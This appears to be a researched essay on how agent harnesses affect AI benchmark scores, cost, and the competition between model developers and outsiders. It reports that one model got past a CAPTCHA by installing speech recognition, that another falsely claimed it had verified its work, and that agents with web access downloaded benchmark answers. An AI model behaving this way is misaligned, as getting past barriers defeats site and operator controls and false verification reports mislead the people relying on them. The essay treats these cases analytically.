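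Public leaderboards show some large gaps between the same model's scores in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness. These figures come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are much larger. On a small set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. Epoch AI found gaps of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 repairs to open-source software.

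Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness had no way to retry a failed tool call, check the work or shorten a long conversation. The improved harness shortened the conversation and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, detected when the agent was going round in circles, and could go back to one of the last ten saved states. These are the average success rates over two runs, in per cent:

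| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be very different. The two harnesses other than the minimal one differ by 9.0, 5.0 and 1.5 points, which is not much more than the differences between the models. Some of these differences may also be due to chance.

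### How far apart two identical runs can be

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They reran unchanged agents and checked whether a new harness changed the results more than a rerun did. An agent rarely gets the same score twice, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Liu and Han cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran one unchanged agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart.

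On a small benchmark, luck matters more. Suppose two harnesses each attempt 45 tasks and succeed about half the time. The standard error of one score, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) ≈ 7.5 points

If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single run, or about 10.5 points. The gap would have to be at least about 21 points to confidently rule out chance.

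Comparing the harnesses task by task reduces the noise. Some tasks are so hard for a model that it fails them in any harness, and others are so easy that it always solves them. These tasks cancel out when both harnesses attempt the same ones, and only tasks with different outcomes affect the comparison. If a fraction *f* of *n* tasks have different outcomes and neither harness is better, the standard error is

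√(*f*/*n*)

In a typical rerun on the hardest tasks, 13% of outcomes changed. This gives √(0.13/45) ≈ 5.4 points with 45 tasks, about half the earlier figure, and 1.7 points with 445 tasks.

Even when two harnesses are compared on the same tasks, 45 tasks aren't many, because only about six will have different outcomes. If the harnesses were equally good, all six would still favour the same one by luck about 3% of the time. If only five tasks differ and all favour the same harness, the figure is 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

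The same arithmetic applies to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If their tasks were as unpredictable as Liu and Han's, the standard error of a difference between two of their averages is about 2.5 points. In that case, GLM-5.1's gain of 13 points is almost certainly real. But chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.2 between three equally good models, close to the 2.37 they measured. Their ratio of 7.8 may therefore show little more than that the three models were nearly equal.

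### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han compared three harnesses as their makers ship them. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode are full products, with separate tools for reading and editing files. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation. The agents had no web access, so they couldn't look up the real repairs. The table gives the number of tasks each agent solved out of the 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified, with extra numbers for reruns. (Technical faults removed two tasks from the first Claude Code run with Qwen3.8-27B and one from the second OpenCode run.)

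| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness scored highest with some models, and the averages over all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first round, a lead of 11 points, but all three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

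Switching the harness changed 13% of the outcomes in a typical comparison, the same as rerunning the same setup, while switching the model changed 26%. Individual harnesses also didn't seem to be better at particular tasks. In 12 cases from the comparisons with the two Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both rounds. The same harness won both times in five of those cases, and the winner changed in the other seven.

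Liu and Han then ran four of the models on about 445 easier tasks, enough to rule out large differences. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text at every step.

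They found the same pattern outside programming, though they tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash there. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

Comparisons of finished products might still miss gains that build up over years of work on a harness. Liu and Han tested this by running Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current version, and cost less than half as much, largely because the old version didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line from the current version also made almost no difference. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Across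 those releases, performance didn't improve significantly, but the agent's token use nearly doubled.

These results are strong evidence that refining a good coding harness doesn't make a good model much better at repairing software. They don't show that harnesses are unnecessary, since even mini-SWE-agent lets the model run commands, read the results and try again.

### The exceptions

Liu and Han did find some real effects, but a harness that lowered one model's score could raise another's. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reasoned for so long that it hit the limit, OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened 34 times, and 33 of those attempts failed. The limit also interrupted 52 attempts in Claude Code, which nearly always prompted the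 model to continue.

On the affected tasks, raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling the model to continue after a cut-off, as Claude Code does, gave no clear improvement, partly because most of the responses that OpenCode had cut off finished within the limit when the model tried again.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. An engineer would choose OpenCode based on DeepSeek's hard-task results alone, but reject it based on the Qwen results alone.

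### What the extra tokens cost

The harness can have a large effect on cost even when it has no detectable effect on success rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Liu and Han couldn't detect any difference in success rates. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

The number of tokens used depends on the length of the standing instructions and tool descriptions, how much of the conversation the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The harness resends the instructions, tool descriptions and saved conversation at every step, so a long conversation uses many tokens even if each new message is short. Claude Code starts with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode with 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent with 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent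 used the most tokens of the three. It took 141 steps on average, compared with Claude Code's 104.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI found a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which corrected the original benchmark and tested three open-weight models in three harnesses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, though its scores differed by only about 1.5 points. Lower costs can also improve capability, because a company can spend the savings on more attempts or longer tasks.

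### When the harness matters as much as the model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude Code with Claude and Codex with GPT. OpenHands, PI and openJiuwen are open-source projects, and DeepSeek makes the fourth harness. This table shows the success rates, in per cent, on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

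| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude scores 8 points higher than GPT in the OpenHands harness but 30 points lower in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure how much scores vary between runs. But Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI, and that 27-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

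Their scores also allow a direct comparison between changing the harness and changing the model. The spread is the gap between the best and worst score, averaged over the models or over the four harnesses:

| Benchmark | Spread between harnesses, same model | Spread between models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| General computer tasks (TUA-Bench) | 9.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Professional work (ALE-CLI) | 10.1 points | 10.5 points |
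| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4) | 14.6 points | 49.2 points |

On two of the benchmarks, the choice of harness mattered almost as much as the choice of model. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model mattered more than three times as much as the harness, mainly because Kimi and DeepSeek did so badly. Among Claude, GPT and GLM, the spreads were 16.4 points between harnesses and 19.0 points between models. Chance accounts for some of these differences. If the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 are as unpredictable as Liu and Han's, the scores from four runs in the same harness would typically spread by 6 or 7 points.

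Most of the specific failures that Li and colleagues describe are mundane. In one task, Kimi had to move some text in an image, and it started the image editor GIMP in a way that left the program waiting for input forever. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so Kimi received no further output before the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after five minutes. Kimi then identified the problem, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and finished. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits when it runs commands in PI, which may be one reason it does well there.

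OpenHands has a different weakness. It stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 55 runs this way. Of these, 48 were Kimi runs, which ended because the model kept calling the editing tool without supplying the text to insert. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

An outside organisation can fix faults like these without training a model, and the gains can be large. But many of the fixes would only bring a model up to the level it already reaches in a better harness, rather than beyond what anyone has seen. Li and colleagues also found failures that better harnesses didn't prevent. In openJiuwen, Kimi failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, and in 35 of those cases it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. The harness routinely prompted Kimi to check its work again, but Kimi often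 reused the same faulty test. One task was to build a simulated games console that drew exactly the right picture. Kimi compared frame 40 of its console's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no differences and declared success.

Guo and colleagues had already argued that performance is a property of the model and harness together. Liu and Han's exceptions support this view, as does a comparison by Starace that Liu and Han cite. Using GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Starace found that the effect of a harness depended significantly on the model.

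### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues used similar models and very different harnesses, so the harness seemed to matter most. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the reverse comparison, with more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents using three models of very different strength (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two simple harnesses. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the harness for 1.5%.

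The same problem affects the variance shares that Dan and colleagues report. They attribute 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the harness and almost all the rest to variation from run to run. But they compared only three models, and two of those solved 96–98% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better model or harness to improve the results.

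Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of professional work, includes a wider range of models. Liu and Han report that its scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. However, a group of twelve will usually span a wider range than a group of five, and most of the results come from single runs. Li and colleagues' scores on their selection of tasks from the same benchmark give a wider range for harnesses, 10.1 points.

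A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can greatly lower the harness's score. Liu and Han describe a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the range across all five harnesses in the comparison. Li and colleagues' results have a related problem, because they counted 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench as failures after errors in the connection to the model cut those runs off. Such failures would matter to a user, but they are little evidence of how well PI organises the work.

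Access to the answers can distort results too. When Liu and Han first ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the agents downloaded the real repair in 312 of 439 attempts. Agents that did this passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for agents that never used the network. If only one of two harnesses has a working web browser, it could score higher because its agents find the answer more often.

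Weaker models often depend more on the harness. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, scores varied between harnesses by 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, and by less than 2 points for the others. But this can't explain why Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower in PI than in OpenHands. The difficulty of the task probably matters more than the strength of the model. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 in Claude Code, so a different harness could hardly raise its score. It fails many of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, which can run for up to eight hours and give the agent far more chances to get stuck. If this explanation is right, standard coding benchmarks understate how much harnesses could add on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

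Some difficult tasks, though, may need better reasoning, which a harness can't easily provide. Ríos-García and colleagues tested an extreme form of help by giving agents the opening steps of a successful earlier attempt. In a machine-learning task with a clear procedure, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. When agents had to identify a molecule from its spectra or work out which ions a solution contained, they improved only if they were given nearly all the steps. The models tested were well behind today's best, but the result suggests that a harness helps most when the agent already has a workable plan and needs help carrying it out.

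### Whether the best harness comes from the developer or an outsider

A model developer knows how it trained its model, but the evidence is mixed on whether its own harness gets the best results from that model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex wasn't the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on any of the three. The differences on Terminal-Bench were only five tasks for Claude and three for GPT, so another run could reverse them. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek's own harness did no better than the others with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Outsiders can evidently build harnesses that compete with the developers' own, but nobody has shown that the outsiders' harnesses are reliably better.

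## Whether models come to do what the harness did

An outsider who builds the best harness for today's models may not keep that advantage for long. If the next models plan, search and check their work without help, anyone can get the same results straight from the model developer.

### Brown's claim and Claude Code's shrinking instructions

Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models, made this argument in June 2025 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a "crutch" that AI will eventually move beyond. He said that before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate harnesses that called GPT-4o many times to get it to work through a problem. Once OpenAI had trained models to reason, engineers could just give them the question, and in many cases the old harnesses made the results worse. Brown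 expected better models to replace most of the harnesses that developers were building around reasoning models too, and he advised them not to spend six months on something they might have to throw away.

He made an exception for companies that use RL to fine-tune a model on their own data, because they can use the same data again when a better model comes out. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of a later interview, he also said that current models have significant abilities nobody has explored. His example is that GPT-5.5 could disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, when it had enough scaffolding and compute. OpenAI puts more effort into better models than into finding the limits of existing ones, so outsiders have a chance to find such abilities first, though perhaps only until the next model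 arrives.

The team behind Claude Code describes a similar trend. Latent.Space quotes Boris Cherny as saying that the team rewrites the product from scratch every three or four weeks, and that it has got simpler. The team has also cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, by 80%. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic explains in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that examples tend to constrain the newest models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes an old rule that told the model to write almost no comments in code. The rule prevented older models from writing incorrect comments, but it was wrong for users who wanted thorough documentation. Newer models can usually judge what to do without such a rule.

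However, a harness with a shorter prompt can still be large. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested had 21 built-in tools, while the open-source harness PI had four. New models also create new work for harness designers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote longer answers than its predecessor, and Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code to it a few weeks before the release, which is earlier than most outside designers can start.

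Developers have trained models to do some of what the harness did. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, a harness can replace it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue its work across such summaries. He thinks this is a general cycle, in which developers train a model to do part of the harness's job and engineers then delete that part of the harness. But the harness still has to support the skill. McAteer also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's earlier reasoning and use compaction.

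### An outsider's lead on ARC-AGI-2

The clearest example of a harness designer losing the lead comes from ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of that benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and has two guesses.

In 2025, many of the best results came from *refinement loops*, in which a system repeatedly improves its answer using feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, calls them the year's defining theme. The company Poetiq built one of the most successful. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's harness has a model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, has the model fix any errors, and combines several independent runs. TechTalks' *Beyond raw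 intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 31% to 54% with this harness.

Johan Land, an independent researcher, then built a system that used three companies' models. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it handles a puzzle:

1. *Early attempts.* The system collects eight answers. If they largely agree, it skips the remaining attempts.
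2. *More attempts.* Otherwise it collects up to 29 answers, of which 21 come from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the model reads the grids as text, in others it sees them as a picture, and in others it writes a program.
3. *Judging.* Three separate calls to GPT-5.2 each read every answer together with the reasoning behind it, then choose a first and a second answer. They can also combine parts of several answers into a new one.
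4. *Scoring.* A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one. The two grids with the most points become the system's two guesses.

The different formats helped because some rules are easier to find in one format than in another. One puzzle involved enlarging a small region. Seven of the ten attempts that used a picture solved it, but none of the 11 that wrote a program did. Another puzzle required following the edge of a shape, and only the programs solved it.

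The judges could also overrule a majority. In one puzzle, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a different wrong answer, and one was right. The judges identified that the attempts disagreed mainly about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. But most of the system's success came from having many varied attempts rather than from this kind of judgement. On the public puzzles, which contain 167 grids to fill in, the full system got 128 right, and a majority vote over the same attempts would have got 120.

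ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, announced Land's verified result on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, Google reported a higher score for an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54.0% |
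| Land's system | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February version | 84.6% |

Land's system scored 20 points more than the best of the models it used, at about 20 times the cost ($38.99 a puzzle instead of $1.90). Tuning to known puzzles is unlikely to be the main reason for the result. Land chose the final settings using the public puzzles, where the system scored 76.1%, but it also scored 72.9% on puzzles he had never seen.

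Land's lead lasted longer than the nine days between the announcements, because he had submitted his system on 15 December, about two months before Google announced its score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says ARC Prize had verified that score. Two months is still a short lead, and Land expected the gap between such systems and single models to narrow.

The sequence fits Brown's prediction, but it doesn't prove that the harness had become useless. Testing that would require running the new model in Land's harness to see whether the harness still raised its score. Google's result may also come partly from the same methods. An earlier version of Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 a puzzle, about twice what Land's system cost, so the mode uses a lot of computation for each answer. Some of that computation may go into making and comparing several attempts, in which case Google has built part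 of what the harness did into its own product.

Harnesses still help newer models on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores much higher in a harness adapted to its provider than in the standard one.

### Training a model to imitate its harness

Models can replace harnesses only if developers can train a model to do what the model and harness did together. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Gai, Block and Risteski tested when this works. They recorded everything that happened while a model solved problems in a harness, then trained a second model, the *student*, to produce the whole record by itself.

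Their most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, on problems from maths competitions. The harness arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, the model made 64 separate attempts at a problem. It then wrote 16 new solutions, each based on four of the attempts, then four solutions based on those 16, and a final one based on those four. With these 85 calls per problem, the model got 43.6% of the problems right, compared with about 31% in a single attempt without the harness.

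Students of the same size levelled off near 36%, less than half of the harness's gain. Training more of their parameters made little difference, and their performance collapsed with the largest trees. But when Gai and colleagues used a student with 4 billion parameters, it did better than the small model in its harness.

The same pattern appeared in simpler tasks with models trained from scratch. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze, student models the same size as the original couldn't match the harness even with more data or longer training, but larger ones could. A student of the same size could learn a simpler harness for a task with nested brackets, at least on problems like those in its training data. In an arithmetic task that took 20 steps, a model trained to write out at least 19 of them did as well without the harness as with it.

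Their theorem offers an explanation. Suppose someone has a map of one-way streets between *N* places and wants to know whether they can get from one place to another. The model in the harness only has to answer questions such as "Is there a street from A to B?" The harness keeps a list of places known to be reachable and uses the model's answers to extend it. After at most *N*² questions, the harness has either found the destination or shown that it can't be reached.

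The student gets the whole map and has to answer without the harness. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, has a fixed number of layers. It can do a lot of work in parallel in each layer, but only a fixed number of steps one after another before it outputs any text, and long routes need more steps than that.

The theorem also covers a student that writes a short chain of reasoning, whose length in tokens can be any fixed multiple of log₂(*n*), where *n* is the size of the map's description. For 1,000 places the description has about a million entries, so log₂(*n*) is about 20. A chain this short doesn't help enough, because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit of fixed depth to check them all in parallel. Gai and colleagues conclude that no student of this kind whose parameter count grows only moderately with the map can be right about every map of every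 size.

The proof assumes that some problems in the class NL are not in the class TC⁰, written NL ⊄ TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Under standard conditions, these include every problem that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve. NL contains problems that need very little memory, and finding out whether a route exists is among the hardest of them. If a student could solve the route problem, every problem in NL would be in TC⁰, which would contradict the assumption.

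The result gives harness designers a reason to think that a simple program around a model can add capability that training the same model may be unable to reproduce. It also suggests that the advantage should be greatest when a task needs a long search, as with the million moves that Meyerson and colleagues got right in the Towers of Hanoi.

Brown can cite the same results, because either a larger student or a longer chain of reasoning closed the gap. Model developers keep building larger models, and their reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, far more than in the short chains the theorem covers. For a company with many customers, one pass through a model slightly more than twice the size could also cost much less than 85 calls to the small one.

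In these experiments, a larger model's success doesn't show that it learned to search in the same way, because it probably also has more mathematical knowledge. The students also learned by imitating records, while developers use reinforcement learning, which may find a shorter way to the answer that the harness never used. But developers could put the larger model in a harness too. Gai and colleagues tried this with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained extensively to write proofs. Trees of up to seven calls didn't detectably improve its results, but a tree with three levels and three branches at each point did. The full record of that larger tree would have been more than five times as long as the student's input could hold, so they couldn't have trained a student on it in the same way.

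### Models that get used to one harness

Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Developers now train their models inside agent products such as Claude Code and Codex, according to *Agent Harness*, a reference page for programmers. The models learn how those products' tools behave and can perform worse when the tools change.

Li and colleagues cite two experiments that support this. In the first, by Kyungmin Kim and colleagues, agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed, while training designed with the harness in mind improved results even in unfamiliar settings. The second used Polar, which can apply reinforcement learning inside any existing harness. The same model gained only 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, but 22.6 points from training in Codex. Plausibly, the model had little left to learn about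 Qwen Code but wasn't used to Codex.

If so, a poor score in an outsider's harness may partly reflect unfamiliar tools. The designer could copy the conventions the model already knows, which leaves less room for new ideas, or train an open-weight model in the new harness, as Cursor does with its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameters of their leading models, so outsiders can't freely retrain the models that most need testing.

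This should favour the developers' own harnesses, yet in Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code and Codex weren't reliably the best ones for their developers' models. Familiarity is apparently one of several influences, and it may matter less for models trained in many different environments. OpenAI said it trained codex-1, an early coding model, in a variety of environments.

### When models write the harness

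A harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can write one. *Agent Harness* describes Meta-Harness, a 2026 system by Lee, Nair and colleagues that automates harness design. It gives a coding agent the source code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. The agent looks for the causes of failures and writes a new version. The system tests that version, adds the results to these files, and repeats.

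On text classification, the resulting harness scored 7.7 points higher than a leading alternative and used a quarter as many tokens. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness beat all the hand-made harnesses in the comparison. Another harness raised scores on 200 Olympiad-level maths problems by 4.7 points, averaged over five models not used in the search. This result matters most to outsiders, because it suggests that a good harness can keep some of its value when a company changes models.

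Automatic design could help small organisations. Land built his system alone in a few months, using AI to write the code and explore different designs. An accounting firm that can't afford a team of harness engineers might be able to pay for a coding agent to study where its harness fails.

But its competitors could do the same, which would make design skill alone a weaker advantage. Money would matter more, because every candidate needs testing. One full run of Land's system on the public puzzles costs about $2,400, so testing 100 versions that way would cost about $240,000. Model developers can run their own models at cost and use new ones before anyone else. They already have models write much of their harness code. Willison, a programmer who took notes on a talk by the Claude Code team, reports that an Anthropic agent called Claude Tag now produces 65% of the code changes that the team's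 product engineers merge.

Even so, the developer with the strongest model may not have the model that is best at designing harnesses. *Agent Harness* summarises a study by Lin and colleagues, which found that a model's ability to improve a harness is separate from its ability to benefit from an improved one, and that performance on ordinary tasks didn't predict either. An outsider could therefore use one company's model to design the harness and another's to work in it.

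### What training can absorb

Models plan, search, summarise and recover from errors by producing text, so developers can train them to do these things better. Developers have already done much of this. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to failures in ten pairs of coding runs, and the model started 180 of them without any prompt from the harness. The harness helped most by making failures visible to the model, for instance by stopping a command that had hung. Better training may lead models to set their own time limits, but some software still has to stop the command.

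Training can't replace permissions in the same way. A bank may let an agent read accounts but require a person to approve any payment. If that rule exists only in the model's parameters, a mistake or a misleading document could lead the model to ignore it. The rule also differs between employees and may change at any time, while the bank may share the same model with all of the developer's other customers. *Agent Harness* therefore advises keeping passwords, approvals and records of what the agent did outside the model's control, and McAteer argues that rules no longer count as permissions if the model itself decides them.

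One of Li and colleagues' cases shows how training for results could weaken such limits. During a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In all three harnesses they describe, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two harnesses ended the run there, and the agent scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue. The model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task for full marks. A developer who trained on the highest-scoring attempts would teach the model to get past the barrier instead of asking.

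Private data is a less clear case. A company can fine-tune a model on its records, and Brown recommends this kind of work. But the training data wouldn't include a payment that arrived this morning, and if the model served several clients, it might reveal one client's information to another. For current or confidential facts, the agent has to look them up in a system that checks who is asking.

These parts of the harness should therefore last longer than techniques for planning or voting, but they do less to advance the frontier. Permissions make an agent safer to use without making it more capable. Access to records can greatly improve an agent's work for one organisation, but the owner of the records controls that access. A hospital could grant access to OpenAI's agent as easily as to a start-up's.

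## What testing on large numbers of users adds

A company that runs a popular agent can learn a lot without access to its customers' records. It can see which edits programmers keep, which answers people reject, and when they repeat a request, more frustrated than before. Benchmarks contain very little of this information, and a company with many users gets it every day. Its value for frontier AI depends on whether it lets a model do things it couldn't do before or just makes people like the model more.

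### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, most other differences between users even out when the groups are large.

Suppose programmers keep 50% of a coding tool's edits, and its engineers want to know whether a new version raises this to 50.5%. To keep things simple, suppose each user receives one edit. The music company Spotify, which publishes advice on such tests, gives this standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

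*n* = 2*σ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest change the engineers want to detect, 0.005, and *σ*² is the variance of the outcome. For something that happens half the time, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other two terms depend on how much risk of error the engineers accept. At the usual 5% significance level, two identical versions will appear to differ in only 5% of tests, which makes *z*₁ 1.96. At 80% power, the test will detect a real change of size *δ* 80% of the time, which makes *z*₂ 0.84. The result is

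*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

Engineers often round this up with the shortcut 16*σ*²/*δ*², which gives 160,000 users in each group. Halving the change they want to detect quadruples the number:

| Change from a 50% rate | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 |

A company with millions of users can therefore find improvements that are too small to detect on a benchmark. Liu and Han needed 445 coding tasks to detect a difference of about 5 points between harnesses. Ten separate changes worth half a point each might add up to the same difference, but someone would first have to detect each one.

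Testing on ordinary use is a poor way to detect advances in frontier capability, though. Suppose one request in 1,000 is very hard, and a new model raises the success rate on those requests from 20% to 60%. That would be a remarkable advance, but it would raise the overall success rate by only 0.04 percentage points. An A/B test would need about 25 million users in each group to detect it. If the engineers could pick out the hard requests and grade the answers reliably, they would need only a few dozen requests.

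### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

A/B tests only compare versions that engineers have already made. Cursor also uses its customers' reactions to train Composer, its coding model. In 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how this works:

1. *Live use.* Programmers work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond. One cycle uses billions of tokens from these interactions.
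2. *Reward signals.* Cursor converts the responses into rewards. For example, a programmer who keeps an edit has given a different signal from one who complains about it.
3. *Update.* An algorithm works out how to adjust the model's parameters in light of the rewards, and Cursor applies the changes.
4. *Checks.* Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't got significantly worse at anything they cover.
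5. *Release.* If the results are good, Cursor gives users the new version and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed matters because users should be reacting to the version that Cursor is training. Feedback on last month's model may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. Even fresh feedback is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches of it to make progress.

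Composer still does most of its learning in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a programmer's computer very accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Testing with real users avoids the errors a model will make when it plays the part of a user.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
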